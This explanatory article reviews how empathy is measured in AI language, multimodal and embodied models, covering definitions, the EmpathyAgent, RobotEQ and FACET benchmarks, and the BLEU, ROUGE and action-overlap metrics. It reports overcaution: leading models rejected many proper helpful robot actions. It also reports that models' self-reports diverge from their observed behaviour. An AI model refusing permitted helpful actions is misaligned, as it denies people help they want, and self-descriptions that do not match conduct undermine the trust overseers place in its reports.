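# Measuring empathy in AI agents: reference-based and reference-free metrics for language and multimodal models

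## What is measured when a machine is called empathetic

Empathy is the capacity to understand what another person is going through and to respond to it emotionally. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers test for something like it in language models, which read and write text; multimodal models, which also handle speech or images; and embodied agents, which are robots or simulated bodies that perceive and act in their surroundings. In a typical test, the system responds to a person in difficulty, who is usually fictional, and researchers score the response. The scores matter more now that people bring real troubles to these systems. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

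Engineers have worked on empathetic machines since the early 1990s, but for most of that time the machines could barely hold a conversation (Lim and Yalçin, 2026, *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*). Kismet, an early social robot, had no language and reacted to people with posture, tone of voice and facial expression. Virtual characters followed, including a counsellor that encouraged healthier habits, which users strongly preferred to a neutral version. Researchers mostly judged these systems by asking the people who had used them. For example, players found it odd that MAX, a game-playing character, cheered when its human opponent won, but a MAX without emotions irritated them more.

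Many of those systems had separate parts for detecting an emotion, choosing a reaction and displaying it, a design their creators took from psychological theory. Large language models have no such design and instead learn supportive language from vast amounts of human writing. Lim and Yalçin note that both generations of designers worked on how a machine expresses empathy and set aside genuine feeling. The move to text changed how empathy is measured, because anyone can store a written reply and score it later without meeting the person it was written for.

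### Empathy and its neighbours

Psychologists do not agree on what empathy is. The psychologist Mark Davis, who has studied empathy since around 1980, told the Association for Psychological Science that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) collected 43 definitions in *Empathy* and did not claim the list was complete.

AI researchers still often start from Davis. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that listen and speak, takes two definitions from Davis's 1983 paper. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels and thinks, and why, while affective empathy is an emotional response to another person's emotional state. A person's capacity for one can differ from their capacity for the other. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which autistic people often had trouble with the cognitive part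 and average levels of the affective part, while psychopathic people showed the reverse. Cognitive empathy also does not guarantee kindness, because manipulating people requires a lot of it.

Empathy and several related qualities can look much the same to an observer. Suppose a man has lost his job. A listener who labels him "sad" has done emotion recognition. A listener who works out that he is mostly ashamed, because he had told his family to expect a promotion, has shown cognitive empathy. A listener whose own mood sinks with his has shown affective empathy. Sympathy is concern for him without sharing his shame, and compassion adds a wish to help. Warmth is a friendly manner, and politeness is following social conventions. A listener can show both without knowing what has happened to him.

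Researchers' instruments blur these distinctions. Davis's questionnaire has four scales of seven items each, according to Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page. One covers perspective taking, which is close to cognitive empathy, and another, "empathic concern", covers sympathy and compassion. The other two cover distress at other people's distress and the habit of imagining oneself into stories. Cuff and colleagues accordingly list Davis's 1983 definition among those that merge empathy with sympathy or leave the difference unclear.

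The blurring changes scores. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents a rubric that scores replies on peer-support forums from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are emotional reactions, interpretations (showing that one has understood) and explorations (asking about what the person has not said). "I feel really sad for you" earns the top mark for emotional reaction, while "I understand how you feel" earns only a weak mark for interpretation because it names no feeling. An older study of physicians that Cuff and colleagues discuss ranked nearly the same two sentences in the opposite order, with "I understand how you feel" as the model empathic reply and "I feel sorry for you" as merely sympathetic.

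### Felt, expressed and perceived

Even with a fixed definition of empathy, a test could try to measure what the system feels, what it expresses, or what the recipient perceives. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) separated these in human therapy. The listener first resonates inwardly with the speaker, then tries to convey this, and the speaker then becomes aware of being understood. The process can fail at any step. For example, a therapist may understand but say nothing, or may speak and be misheard.

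*The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) reports that outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlated only weakly with the clients' ratings, and sometimes not at all. Therapists' ratings of themselves agreed little better with their clients' ratings. So a score for one phase is poor evidence about another, even among humans.

What a machine feels, if anything, is the hardest thing to measure. The best recent evidence comes from a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each one. They then gave it twelve messages from imaginary users, including one whose dog had died and another who had received an eviction notice. The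 "loving" pattern was active before the reply in all twelve. When the researchers strengthened the "hostile" pattern while the model processed an activity, its preference for that activity fell. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions. They shape what the model writes, but the researchers stress that they do not imply any subjective experience, and whether the model feels anything is still open.

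Measuring perceived empathy, or how far the person addressed feels understood and cared for, requires asking that person. Sharma and colleagues decided against asking people in mental distress, because such ratings are hard to obtain and asking carries ethical risks. In many benchmarks the person is invented, so there is nobody to ask. Perceived empathy also depends on more than the response, since people rate the same words lower once they learn that a machine wrote them.

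That leaves expressed empathy, which is empathy shown in words, voice or action, whether or not the system feels anything. Almost all benchmarks measure this, largely because anyone can inspect the recorded output. Sharma and colleagues also point to psychotherapy research that has linked expressed empathy to good outcomes, which is a better reason. But that research was on human helpers, and Barrett-Lennard defined the term more strictly than the benchmarks do. For him, a listener who mirrors someone's words and seems concerned, but has no inner response, has not expressed empathy. Applying the therapy findings to machines assumes that the lack of an inner response makes no difference to outcomes.

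### Asking a model about its own feelings

One well-known study does try to measure feeling. *Apathetic or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023), defines a model's empathy as the way its feelings change when it is presented with a situation. The study uses 428 situations, collected from 18 psychology papers, that each provoke one of eight negative emotions in people, such as anger, guilt or jealousy.

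First, the model fills in a standard mood questionnaire with ten positive items ("excited") and ten negative ones ("upset"), scoring each from 1 to 5, so each half totals between 10 and 50. The prompt then describes a situation and tells the model to imagine being the protagonist. Finally, the model fills in the questionnaire again, answering only in numbers. Huang and colleagues put 1,266 people through the same steps. The comparison with people is narrower than one would expect from the headline number, because they tested people on at most five situations from each of 36 groups, or 180 in total.

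| | Positive mood before | Average change | Negative mood before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | none significant |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 43.0 | −4.1 | 34.2 | +3.3 |

GPT-4 looks very emotional here in large part because its initial scores were extreme. Its positive mood score started almost as high as possible, and its negative score started as low as possible. After the bad news, its positive score was about 22, close to the human score of about 23, but its negative score was about 32, compared with 24 for people. Other mismatches were stranger. When the protagonist learns that an acquaintance paid far less for the same purchase, people feel worse, but the models reported less negative emotion than before. All of these models are long out of date, so the method is now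 of more interest than the scores.

The method can show whether a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. This matters because a system that cannot tell which events upset people can comfort them only by luck. The method cannot show that the model feels anything, because a model that had only learned how people write about such events would give the same numbers.

It is also doubtful that the study measures empathy. The definition that Cuff and colleagues settled on requires the empathiser to recognise that the emotion started with somebody else, but in this study the bad thing happens to the model's own character, and the model doesn't reply to anyone. Huang and colleagues did look for effects beyond the questionnaire by having GPT-3.5-Turbo describe various demographic groups. Its refusals rose from 0% with no situation to 29.5% after negative situations and 12.5% after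 positive ones. The situations therefore alter later output, but this test doesn't show how the model treats a person in trouble.

### A hard case with two robots

The definitions can also be applied to actions. For example, a man comes home, sits down with his head in his hands and wants to be left alone. One robot brings him a glass of water and says it is sorry he has had such a hard day, while another quietly leaves the room.

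The robot with the water has probably recognised the emotion, and it is warm and polite. But it has failed at goal inference, which is working out what a person wants or needs without being told. Its kind words come close to performative empathy, meaning stock phrases of concern that do not address the person's need. An observer who did not know that the man wanted the robot to leave might still rate it highly.

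The robot that left did what he wanted, but perhaps it had finished cleaning. Barrett-Lennard held that empathy "cannot be formularized on an action level", and leaving the room can be considerate or cold depending on the household. A single departure therefore doesn't show whether the robot understood anything. A researcher would have to change one fact, such as making the man want company, and see whether the robot now stays. If it leaves both times, it understood nothing about him. Luo and colleagues apply this kind of variation to speech. They place the sentence "Then just give him some money" in a conversation about a struggling relative and in another about a political candidate, then score how much the model's replies differ.

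The example of the quiet robot also shows a gap in rubrics for text. All three categories that Sharma and colleagues use concern what a supporter writes, so silence gets no credit, even when it is appropriate. Benchmarks for embodied agents need other criteria, and one of them, EmpathyAgent (2025), scores understanding, planning and action separately.

### Two ways to score, and two ways to go wrong

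A reference-based metric scores how closely a response matches a reference answer, a stored response that the benchmark treats as correct or good. For the man with his head in his hands, the benchmark's makers might store "leave the room quietly", and a program would compare each robot's action with that. The comparison takes little work, and a program can give the same response the same score every time. But people can be kind in more than one way, so a robot that dimmed the lights and then left might lose marks for the dimming.

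A reference-free metric has a judge rate the response against stated criteria, often a rubric, instead of comparing it with a stored answer. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare the responses of other models. A judge can give credit to a good response that nobody foresaw, such as the dimmed lights, but the score then depends on the judge as well as on the response.

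Either kind of score can lack reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent ratings agree, or construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. For example, if empathy is measured by counting how often a reply contains the word "sorry", two people counting will almost always agree, so the score is highly reliable. But it is a poor measure of empathy, because a robot that apologised ten times to someone who wanted silence would score highly.

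A model's answers to a questionnaire can be consistent without matching how people rate its behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models 300 questions about typical model behaviour, thirty times each. The answers were highly consistent, with an internal reliability of at least .93 (the maximum is 1) on each of five traits. Then 151 people rated what the models wrote. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was .09, close to zero. The two showed much agreement only on wordiness, where the correlation was .40, and even that figure is uncertain with so few models.

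Contreras studied traits such as caution and deference, not moods, so the result does not refute Huang and colleagues, but it does mean that steady answers to a questionnaire are not evidence that the answers predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) attributes part of the problem to method, because earlier studies gave models the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate sessions. It argues that self-reports match behaviour in some cases but not others. Even if that is right, researchers still have to check each time whether they match.

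Rating real replies avoids that problem, but validity is still an issue. The trained raters that Sharma and colleagues employed agreed well, at 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their rubric gives no credit for a reply that only offers advice, such as "Try talking to friends". Luo and colleagues hold that in most daily conversation people show empathy by being helpful, and they count an intention to help as part of a supportive reply. The same advice could therefore get credit from only one of the teams, and agreement among raters would not settle which team is right.

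*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) found this problem across the field. Definitions of empathy were absent or abstract, which lowered construct validity, and researchers focused on emotional empathy at the expense of cognitive empathy. *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, a later paper by Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, tested models adapted to one definition of empathy on tasks built around another. Differences between the definitions significantly affected performance, so a model that detects empathy well on one benchmark may do badly on another simply because the second defines empathy differently.

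## From understanding a situation to choosing an action

One way to measure empathy is to split a response into stages and test each one. An agent that acts first works out from a scene what has happened to a person, what they feel and why (scenario understanding). It then infers the person's unstated need (goal inference) and chooses steps that would meet that need with the actions available (action planning).

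An agent can pass one stage and fail the next. *EmpathyAgent* (Chen, Ge et al., 2025) describes a nurse who comes home from a long shift to find that her children have made a mess of the living room. She fetches toilet paper, cleans up and sits down to rest. Suppose a robot describes all of this correctly, then brings her more toilet paper and offers to take care of the mess. The mess is already gone and she is tired, so the robot has understood the scene but not what she wants. Suppose another robot works out that she wants to relax and decides to run her a bath, but its controls let it turn the tap on and not off. That robot has failed at planning. The paper's annotators preferred that the robot bring her some water and switch on the television.

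A test of the final action alone would hide these differences. A robot that understands the nurse perfectly but has no suitable action to take would fail it. Separate tests of understanding and action choice can, in principle, show which step failed.

### The construction of EmpathyAgent

Chen and colleagues set their benchmark in VirtualHome, a simulated home where characters can walk around, pick up objects and operate appliances. They had a language model invent 100 characters, each with a personality, profession, hobbies, relationships and life experiences. They also made 20 videos, averaging 16 seconds, of a character doing something simple, such as fetching a book and sitting on the sofa with it. For every pairing of a character with a video, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo wrote five scenarios that would explain the behaviour, each with a remark of up to 15 words that the character makes to themselves.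 This gives 10,000 samples, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

GPT-4-turbo also wrote two possible responses to each scenario. To vary the responses, Chen and colleagues based each on a different conversation from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of human conversations that show empathy. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then chose the more empathetic response. People made this choice and wrote down their reasons for only five examples, which GPT-4o used as a guide.

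In all five examples, the preferred response includes a drink and has exactly one more action than the rejected response. The written reasons are about personality and circumstances, but GPT-4o could have picked up the simpler rule that doing more is kinder. If it did, this bias affects all 10,000 labels.

A model under test receives the character's profile, the video and the remark, but not the scenario. It then faces three challenges:

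- **Scenario understanding:** write a description of what is going on.
- **Empathetic planning:** write a plan of up to 40 words for helping the person.
- **Empathetic actions:** list actions that the simulator can carry out, followed by something to say to the person.

Chen and colleagues score the results both against stored answers and with a machine judge's ratings on up to eight criteria.

None of the challenges isolates goal inference. The planning challenge comes closest, and Chen and colleagues call it "goal inference" at one point, but the model never has to state what the person wants. Its plan also has to use phrases that match the permitted actions almost word for word, so the planning and action challenges differ mostly in format. The model starts each challenge afresh from the same inputs, so an error in describing the scene does not carry over into the plan. This makes each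 score easier to interpret, but it also means the benchmark does not test the stages as a connected sequence.

In the action challenge, the model can choose from 50 actions or do nothing.

| Kind of action | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object and put it on a table | 28 | Mug of water, pillow, candle, wall phone |
| Operate something where it stands | 10 | Switch on the radio, switch off the bedroom lamp, open the fridge |
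| Sit down | 4 | On the bed, on the kitchen bench |
| Do a combined task | 8 | Cook chicken, put a book into a box |

Each action is a label for a short script. To fetch toilet paper, for example, the simulated robot walks to the roll, grabs it, walks to the table and puts it down. The model only chooses the label, so the challenge tests decisions and not movement.

### The lawyer and his coins

Chen and colleagues use one character as a worked example in several of their prompts. He is an aggressively ambitious lawyer who collects rare coins. He grew up poor and worked several jobs to pay for law school. He is single and distant from his family. In the video, he walks to a chair, sits down and says, "Ah... a new addition to the collection..."

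An observer can tell from these cues that he has a new coin and is probably pleased with it. In the stored scenario, he has also just come home to a quiet apartment after a long day of court sessions. Nothing he says or does points to a day in court, so a model can only guess that from his profession.

The annotators thought the man was tired after his long day and wanted to become absorbed in his hobby. A plan to meet both needs would make him comfortable and give him somewhere to keep his coin records. Using only permitted actions, the robot would fetch a mug of water and a folder, switch on the radio, and then explain what it had done. The rejected response was nearly the same but left out the folder. Water and music would suit almost any tired person, so only the folder shows that the robot considered this man's interests.

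The preferred answer is still open to doubt, because the man in the scenario is fictional and nobody can check what he wants. He is examining a coin and might want silence and a bright light, but the listed actions only allow the robot to turn the radio on and the bedroom lamp off. He might also want somebody to admire the coin, since he lives alone and is not close to his family.

The lawyer's two movements, walking to a chair and sitting down, also appear in different situations. When a doctor makes them, the stored explanation is a difficult case at the hospital. When the head of a start-up makes them, she is thinking about her next strategic move, and the example plan is to bring her coffee and a book. When an artist sits down and says "nice work", the plan is to do nothing and compliment him. The text contains almost all the differences between these people, so a model could probably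 do well on these examples without watching the video.

### What the design leaves out

There are only 20 videos, so each one appears in 500 samples. A real person's posture might show whether they are sitting down from exhaustion or satisfaction, but here the same recording is used for both.

The person in the video also cannot respond. A robot that is unsure whether somebody wants company could ask, and Sharma and colleagues' rubric for text gives credit for exploring what a person has not said. In EmpathyAgent, a model can ask a question in its closing remark, but the test ends there, so the model cannot wait for the answer before it acts. The design therefore rewards a confident guess even when a considerate person would hold back.

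The action list limits the robot's kindness to household service, and more than half of the actions involve fetching things. Chen and colleagues open their paper with a stranger at a hospital who offers a frightened patient a hug, but their robot cannot touch anyone. It also cannot leave the room, close a door or turn off a radio, and it has to say something even if it chooses to do nothing. It therefore could not act like the robot that quietly left a man alone with his head in his hands.

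The list also contains contradictions. The instructions permit the robot to fetch a book, then give fetching a book as an example of an action that is not permitted. A model that followed the warning would avoid books, yet two of the five preferred examples include a book. In another example, the robot switches on a bedroom lamp for an anxious person who has just moved house, although the list only permits switching the lamp off.

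A fixed list does have advantages. Any answer that keeps to it will run in the simulator, and a program can compare two answers without interpreting free text.

In *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) relax several of these restrictions. They recorded 30 people acting out everyday situations, such as feeling cold or spilling water, to produce about 10,000 samples of 5 to 15 seconds with sound, video or both. The model describes an action in its own words. People also did far more of the labelling than in EmpathyAgent. Language models proposed actions for each recording, and annotators changed 98% of the proposals, altering 58% of the characters on average. Some of these changes may be rewording, but they suggest that people would also have changed many of EmpathyAgent's responses if asked to.

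When Gu and colleagues moved their trained model onto a physical robot, they again had to limit it to a fixed list of actions. The robot could only perform its programmed behaviours, so it carried out the model's answer "Celebrate with him" by waving. The robot can ask for confirmation before it touches someone or gives medical help, and it can ask for clarification or abstain when the situation is ambiguous. But the model sometimes committed to one action when the evidence supported several.

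### Judging proposed actions

A group at Tongji University has changed the task differently, by giving models actions to judge. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows models a still image from a robot's viewpoint and has them judge whether a proposed action is proper. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the image with a short video. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) has models predict which of several acceptable actions a particular person would prefer.

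| Benchmark | Date | Data | Best model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotEQ | May 2026 | 2,035 scenes, 3,171 action judgments, 3,300 questions about space | GPT-5.5: 73.9 | 89.6 |
| RobotEQ-Video | September 2026 | Over 2,000 videos, over 16,000 labelled actions | GPT-5.6-Luna: 79.5 | 86.9 |
| RobotEQ 3.0 | September 2026 | 1,800 scenes, each with choices from 10 people | MiMo-VL-7B-RL: 74.8 | Not measured |

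The scores use different formulas, so the rise from 73.9 to 79.5 does not show progress. The RobotEQ figure is the Macro-F1 score for action judgments. An F1 score combines the share of a model's "proper" verdicts that are correct with the share of proper actions it finds. Fang and colleagues calculate F1 separately for proper and improper actions and average the two, so a model cannot do well by approving everything. The RobotEQ-Video figure averages Macro-F1 with plain accuracy and two measures of agreement with individual annotators.

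Most of the scenes in RobotEQ are AI-generated images, because Fang and colleagues found only about 200 suitable real photographs. At least three people judged each action, and the majority decided. The researchers removed actions that one could judge without seeing the picture, which avoids the weakness of EmpathyAgent's videos. The spatial questions are about where a robot should stand or walk, for instance to keep out of a photographer's shot.

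Propriety is broader than empathy. The benchmark covers seven social matters, including safety, privacy and politeness, and a robot can respect all three without knowing what anybody feels. Sensitivity is the closest to empathy, since it involves emotional states and wishes that people leave unstated. GPT-5.5 came close to human judgment on politeness and privacy, but most models struggled with sensitivity. Newer models were not always better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9 on action judgments, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.9.

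Fang and colleagues also gave models written guidance on social norms. The guidance raised the score of one weaker model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, from 60.3 to 69.2 on the generated images, but GPT-5.5 stayed at about 72. GPT-5.5's remaining errors probably come from misreading situations or misapplying norms, rather than from lacking information about those norms.

GPT-5.5 sometimes selected too much intervention and sometimes too little. When children reached for dangerous medicines in a pharmacy, it accepted forceful interventions where the annotators wanted gentler ones. When a man was changing clothes with his bedroom door open, it was reluctant to have the robot close the door. In a counselling room where the visitors had quarrelled and fallen silent, it accepted only keeping still, but the annotators thought the robot should offer water or get ready to hand over a tissue.

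The answer labelled correct in the counselling case is debatable, because some counsellors would let the silence continue. The annotators who agreed on it were a small group of similar people, none of them counsellors. All had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity.

Videos let a model see how a situation develops. Che and colleagues checked that this matters by having people judge actions from either a whole video or a single frame. People did better with the whole video. Most of the clips last 6 to 10 seconds. Four annotators judged each action, and the researchers dropped actions on which the annotators disagreed too much.

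Leading models were too cautious. On the generated videos, GPT-5.6-Luna accepted 74% of the actions that people considered proper and rejected 85% of those they considered improper, while human judges accepted 90% and rejected 88%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious than GPT-5.6-Luna, accepting only 65% of the proper actions and rejecting 88% of the improper ones. Some small models were too permissive. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B accepted 99% of proper actions but rejected only 18% of improper ones. A robot that relied on one of the leading models would seldom do anything offensive, but it would miss many chances to help. Che and colleagues tested 48 models and acknowledge that these may not include the most advanced.

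Judging an action, as in RobotEQ, is also easier in one respect than choosing one, as EmpathyAgent requires, because a model that correctly approves of bringing a tissue might never have suggested it unprompted. However, RobotEQ gives credit for many different good actions in the same scene, while EmpathyAgent stores one preferred response.

### Whose preference counts

Dropping the cases on which annotators disagree makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases where kindness depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues studied that disagreement. They showed ten people the same 1,800 scenes, each with five socially acceptable actions, and asked them to select the actions they preferred. The participants chose 2.24 actions per scene on average.

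Each participant also filled in a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, trust in robots and desire for autonomy. It included two scales from Davis's empathy questionnaire, perspective taking and empathic concern. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could predict a person's choices better when given that person's answers.

All 18 models scored higher with profiles. The smallest gain was about 2 points, and the largest was from 54.6 to 71.4, for Qwen3.5-4B. In one scene, a wheelchair user moves through a crowded tourist attraction. Without a profile, most models had the robot act as a tour guide. Given one participant's profile, they moved towards that participant's choices, which were to keep the wheelchair user safe, give information about access and ask before helping.

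These gains are probably overstated because, for each pairing of a person and a model, Zhang and colleagues report the result from whichever part of the profile worked best. Giving the whole profile sometimes made predictions worse, and with some pairings even the best part did worse than no profile.

The scoring formula is a bigger problem. Half of the score measures how closely the model's selection matches the person's, and the other half measures how often the selection includes at least one of the person's choices. Participants chose 2.24 of the five actions on average, so a model that always selected all five would score around 80 out of 100, higher than any model in the study. Some of the apparent benefit of profiles could therefore come from models selecting more actions rather than predicting the person's choices more accurately.

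The participants were also choosing on behalf of somebody else. In the tourist scene, the answer changed with the participant's profile, not the wheelchair user's. A robot that learned from these data would learn what onlookers with certain traits like to see, which might not be what the wheelchair user wants.

### Do the stages hang together?

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models and found that models that read people better often do not respond to them better. Their test, FACET, has 480 expert-written items in both English and Chinese and covers ten abilities in three groups.

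Perception tasks test whether a model can recognise emotions, stated or hidden. In one item, a woman catches her husband deleting messages from a former girlfriend and asks whether he would like her to leave them to it. The model has to identify the dissatisfaction or anger behind her question. Cognition tasks include predicting how someone will feel, choosing a socially suitable response and rating the severity of a psychological crisis. Both groups of tasks have correct answers, so Lv and colleagues report accuracy.

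Interaction involves replying to someone in distress, and judges compare the replies of two models at a time. Lv and colleagues turn the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a higher rating means winning more of these comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Interaction rating, Chinese | Interaction rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1,088 | 1,041 |
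| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 53.4% | 994 | 1,079 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1,252 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1,214 | 1,263 |

GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models on accuracy in both languages, but last on interaction in Chinese and eighth in English. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 ranked seventh on accuracy in Chinese and sixth in English, but second and first on interaction. When judges compared the two directly and had a preference, they chose GPT-5's reply 11.5% of the time in Chinese and 1.4% in English. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and interaction is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, this is not good evidence of a negative relationship, but it does not support the idea that better recognition leads to better replies.

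One item shows how a reply can suggest actions without showing much understanding of the situation. A woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao's reply identified that contrast as the source of her hurt. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a menu of options. Lv and colleagues found that models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" tended to get lower ratings, so the judges were penalizing something close to performative empathy.

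GPT-5's low rating is partly due to its style. The criteria penalise lists and formal language, and GPT-5's lowest English rating was 604, for natural expression. But its English rating for emotion regulation, which means offering coping strategies that fit the situation, was 1,474, second only to Kimi K2. GPT-5 could evidently give useful help in English while sounding unnatural. Interaction is therefore not a single ability either, and the average rating hides this large difference.

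The accuracy scores have a weakness too, because each item has only one official answer. In one item, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the day before the wedding the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything unusual. The official answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Many thoughtful people would tell her to speak to the groom, but that answer is marked wrong. For emotions, the model must exactly match the experts' choice from 62 categories. Some of the errors must be reasonable disagreements, and this noise would weaken any measured link between recognition and interaction.

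Hidden emotions were the hardest to recognise for almost every model. In English, the best score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 38.3%, compared with 59.7% for openly expressed emotions. When a junior employee answered vague criticism with "So do you have any specific suggestions?", most models identified the emotion as hurt, while the experts identified dislike and dissatisfaction. The difference matters for goal inference because someone who is hurt may want comfort, while someone who is quietly resisting may want support in standing their ground.

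The nine models date from 2025, so their ranking is no longer current. EmpathyAgent's even older results show a similar split. GPT-4o matched the stored answers best on scenario understanding and planning, but on actions it ranked below GPT-4-turbo and an earlier GPT-4 model with vision. Choosing from a list of unfamiliar labels is a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it understands people well.

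Rankings like these show that a model can do well at one stage and worse at another, but not whether improving one stage would improve the next. Two of the robot studies came closer to testing this experimentally. Gu and colleagues had annotators write down each person's state or need as well as the best action. Training a model to produce both improved its actions by an average of only 1.53% over training on actions alone. Understanding the need may contribute little, or the action labels may already contain most of the same information, since a model that learns to bring a blanket to shivering people has in effect learned that they are cold.

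Che and colleagues intervened at an earlier stage by giving Qwen3-VL-30B the detailed descriptions they had used to generate the videos, along with the videos themselves. The model then judged actions more accurately, so at least some of its bad judgments came from failing to recognize what was happening in the scene.

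## Scoring a response against a reference answer

A reference-based metric measures how close a response comes to the reference answer. Researchers borrowed most of these metrics from other fields: BLEU from machine translation, ROUGE from text summarisation, and CIDEr and SPICE from image captioning. Good answers in those fields tend to be worded alike, as with two translations of "the cat is asleep", but two kind replies to a grieving friend may have no words in common.

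### Comparing words

BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program finds the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference, separately for single words (p₁), pairs (p₂), runs of three (p₃) and runs of four (p₄). A repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so "water water water" gains nothing. The usual version, BLEU-4, combines the four shares:

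BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the response. A response half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. Because the formula multiplies the shares, a response with no four-word run in common with the reference scores 0, unless the program adds a small constant.

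ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both the response and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this subsequence separately by the length of the response and the length of the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

For the tired nurse in EmpathyAgent, the annotators wanted water and the television. Suppose the reference plan is "Bring her some water and turn on the television", and three robots propose other plans.

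| Proposed plan | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Bring her some water and turn on the vacuum | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Bring her some water and switch on the radio | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Offer the nurse a drink and put a show on | 0 | 0.21 |

The radio plan shares 7 of its 9 words with the reference, 5 of its 8 two-word sequences, 3 of its 7 three-word sequences and 2 of its 6 four-word sequences, so it scores 0.51. The last plan scores worst, although it means almost the same as the reference. The plan in which the robot starts vacuuming around an exhausted woman scores best because it differs from the reference by only one word.

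CIDEr also compares n-grams but gives more weight to those that are rare across all the references. SPICE converts each text into a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and measures how much the two lists overlap.

BERTScore is designed to compare meanings. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. BERTScore pairs each word in the response with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. Pairing each word in the reference with the most similar word in the response gives recall, and the final score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. The third robot would get some credit, since "drink" is close to "water". The response that mentions the vacuum would probably still score high, because the rest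 of that sentence is identical to the reference.

### Comparing actions

For lists of actions, Chen and colleagues use three other metrics. The simplest is Overlap:

Overlap = 2 × common actions / total actions in both lists

The score ranges from 0, when the lists have no actions in common, to 1, when they contain the same actions. Papers usually multiply it by 100, as they do with BLEU.

The prompt Chen and colleagues use to test models gives two "correct" example answers. In one, the robot fetches a glass of water and a folder and switches on the radio. In the other, it fetches a mug of water and switches on the television. If one were the reference and the other the response, Overlap would be 2 × 0 / 5 = 0. Both robots bring water, but the glass and the mug have different labels, so the program gives no credit for their similarity. A mug on the kitchen table and a mug on the bedroom table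 also have different labels.

Overlap ignores the order of actions, but the longest common subsequence (LCS), which works on actions as it does on words, takes it into account. Order can matter. For example, "open the fridge, close the fridge" leaves the fridge shut, while the same actions reversed leave it open. The overlap between these two lists is 1, but their LCS is one action out of two. For most of EmpathyAgent's actions, though, order hardly affects the person, as when the radio comes on before or after the water arrives.

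The third metric, TF-IDF, gives rare actions more weight. Chen and colleagues do not give their formula, but *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard one for words. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in a text, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of all texts to texts that contain the word. If half of all reference lists included a mug of water and one in a hundred included a folder, the folder would have more than six times the weight of the mug. This weighting suits the case of the coin-collecting lawyer, where the folder was the only personal touch.

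The lawyer's stored answer is a mug of water, a folder and the radio. Other answers to him would score as follows.

| Response | How the benchmark treats it | Overlap | LCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, folder, mug of water | Same actions, reverse order | 1.00 | 1 action |
| Mug of water, radio | Annotators judged it less empathetic | 0.80 | 2 actions |
| Glass of water, folder, radio | "Correct" in the test prompt | 0.67 | 2 actions |
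| Mug of water, television | "Correct" in the test prompt | 0.40 | 1 action |

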